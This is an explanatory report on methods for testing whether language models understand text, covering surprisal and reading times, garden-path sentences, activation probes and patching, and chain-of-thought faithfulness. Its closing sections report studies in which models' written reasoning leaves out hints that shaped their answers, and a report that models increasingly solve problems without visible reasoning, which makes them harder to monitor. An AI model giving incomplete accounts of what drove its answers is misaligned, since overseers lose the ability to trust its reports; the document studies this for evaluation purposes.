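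*The Depth of a Prediction* describes a study that calculated surprisal from every layer (each successive stage of computation) in 30 models. Surprisal from intermediate layers matched reading times better than surprisal from the final layer. But the researchers picked the best layer for each dataset after seeing the results, which overstates the match.

Even a perfect match with reading times would show only that a model shares people's expectations, not that it understands. Someone who doesn't know where Presley was born will be surprised by "Tupelo" and still understand the sentence. Someone who has memorised a song in a foreign language can predict every word without understanding any.

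The title of *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) states a finding that makes the same point. An n-gram model predicts a word from only the few words before it, using counts of how often they occurred together, so it can't keep track of a story. If predictions of roughly that kind match reading times best, the match can't measure how well a model follows the text.

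### Sentences that invite a wrong first reading

Surprisal poorly predicts reading difficulty in garden-path sentences, which lead readers to a wrong interpretation that they then have to abandon. The classic example is "The horse raced past the barn fell." Most readers take "raced" as the main verb and get confused when they reach "fell". The sentence means "The horse that was raced past the barn fell."

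To test surprisal theory on garden-path sentences, researchers first measure how much reading time increases with each bit of surprisal in ordinary sentences. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) explains that if surprisal fully accounts for difficulty, the same relation should hold for garden paths. But people slow down far more on them than surprisal predicts, at least when it is calculated with standard models.

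One explanation is that readers need extra time to rebuild the sentence's structure. *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (2026) pursues this idea. Another explanation is that the theory is right but the models' probabilities differ from people's. In *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model with suitable probabilities could exist. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on garden-path sentences so that its surprisal matched human reading times more closely, then tested it on sentences with different ambiguous verbs.

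| Example | Share of the human slowdown predicted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The girl fed the lamb remained calm. | 7% | 73% |
| The girl found the lamb remained calm. | 19% | 83% |
| When the girl attacked the lamb remained calm. | 15% | 73% |

These figures are for the smallest GPT-2 model and the word after "remained", where the earlier research had focused. Training on one kind of sentence also improved predictions for the other two. After training, the models predicted reading times in ordinary text better than before but were somewhat worse at predicting the text itself.

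The failure of standard models is therefore not enough to refute surprisal theory. But Yoshida and colleagues point out that if researchers can train a model until its probabilities fit, perhaps no reading times could count against the theory. As a check, they tried the method on a difference between two kinds of relative clause that most researchers attribute to memory rather than prediction. The best model captured only 22 per cent of the difference, so the method evidently can't fit everything, though more training data might change that.

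The training adjusted the model's surprisal to match people's without any test of whether the model had worked out who fed whom. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, tested comprehension directly with questions. After "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", they asked whether the man hunted the deer. The expected answer was no, because "the deer" is the subject of "ran".

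People gave that answer to only 13 per cent of such questions, far less often than if they had guessed. They saw each word for less than half a second and couldn't look back. The expected answer is also debatable, since the sentence doesn't rule out that the man was hunting that deer. Still, the result fits other evidence that readers often keep their first interpretation. Readers slow down at words like "ran" in such sentences, so their reading times would suggest they had noticed the problem, even when their answers show they hadn't resolved it.

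### Reading information from a model's activations

With access to a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, an evaluator can look for information about the text directly by training a probe, as de Langis and colleagues did with story contradictions. To build one for the story about Ana's mountain hut, an evaluator would:

1. Write several hundred stories, half with a hut that has a window and half with a hut that doesn't.
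2. Run the model on each story and save its activations at the same point, such as the end of the last sentence.
3. Train the classifier on most of the stories to tell from the activations whether the hut has a window.
4. Test it on the remaining stories, which should use different wording.

If the probe is right 95 per cent of the time, the activations contain the information in some form, but the model may not use it. The activations carry traces of most of the words in the input, and the probe may have learned to combine them into an answer that the model never computes.

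Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict the labels. Since random labels mean nothing, a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. The difference between accuracy on the real task and on the control task is the probe's selectivity. Suppose one probe scores 96 per cent on the real task and 91 per cent on the control, while a simpler probe scores 94 and 65. The selectivities are

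first probe: 96 − 91 = 5 points

simpler probe: 94 − 65 = 29 points

The simpler probe is slightly less accurate but much better evidence about the model, because it can learn less by itself.

Another useful control is an untrained model with random weights. *The Depth of a Prediction* cites research that used models' activations to predict reading times and found that untrained networks of the same size achieved much of the same fit. If a probe for the window works nearly as well on an untrained model, training did not put the information there.

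Even a selective probe doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds. Showing this requires changing the activations and checking whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas did this in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021). They trained two models, BART and T5, on texts that describe several beakers of coloured liquid and then give instructions, such as to drain the first beaker. The models had to write the next instruction.

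Probes could partly recover the contents of each beaker after the instructions, although the text gave only the initial contents and the changes. The researchers then took two texts with the same beginning, one in which an instruction emptied the first beaker and one in which an instruction emptied the second. They copied the activations for the second beaker from the second text into the first. Neither text described two empty beakers, but the combined activations should represent them. The instructions the models wrote next were consistent with two empty beakers more often than those they wrote from either unaltered text. For instance, the models were less likely to drain a beaker that was supposed to be empty.

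This is stronger evidence of a situation model than a probe alone would provide, because the altered information affected what the models wrote. But the effect was imperfect, the models are small by current standards, and a few beakers are much simpler than a story. Copying activations can also transfer more than the intended fact.

An evaluator could try the same with the hut by copying activations from a story with no windows into one with a window, then asking for the stage-set description. If the window disappears from the description and nothing else changes, the model was probably using the information about the window in those activations. If the description stays the same, the model may have relied on activations elsewhere, so the evaluator should try other layers and words before concluding that it ignored the window.

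### Written reasoning and think-aloud reports

Many language models write out reasoning before they answer, which looks like thinking aloud. An evaluator could sort the sentences of that reasoning into Kraal and colleagues' categories to see whether a model mostly restates a passage or makes inferences from it.

The main difference is that a think-aloud report is supposed to leave the reader's thinking unchanged, while a model's written reasoning is reactive by design, in Russo and colleagues' terms, because it becomes part of the input the model uses to produce its answer.

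Amouyal and colleagues measured how large the effect can be. On sentences like the one about the deer, GPT-5 answered 32 per cent of the questions correctly at a low reasoning setting and 55 points more at a high one. The smallest Qwen3 model did 35 points worse when allowed to reason. An evaluator can therefore infer little from a score with reasoning about what a model would understand without it, and should report scores for both conditions.

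A model's written reasoning may not report everything behind its answer, even when the reasoning changes that answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models example questions whose right answer was always option A, and then a new question. The models became more likely to choose A, but their reasoning hardly ever mentioned the pattern. They gave plausible reasons instead, much like the people Nisbett and Wilson asked to explain their behaviour.

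Models trained specifically to reason do better, but not reliably. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints about the answer to questions and looked at cases where a model had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Newer models may differ, so an evaluator has to repeat the test on the model being evaluated.

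An evaluator can also alter a model's reasoning and see whether its answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then let the models finish. If the final answer stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on the part that was cut or changed. How often the answer changed varied widely from task to task. For the hut story, the evaluator could change "the hut has no windows" to "the hut has one window" in the model's reasoning and see whether its answer follows the altered reasoning or the story. A model that notices and corrects the error would also keep its original answer, so the evaluator should read the rest of the reasoning as well.

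Written reasoning is also becoming a less complete record. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. This creates a problem for evaluators similar to the one created by a skilled reader's automatic steps. If a model answers a question about the hut correctly without writing anything about the window, it may have carried out the missing step in its activations or found a shortcut. The evaluator then has to change the story or the activations to find out which.
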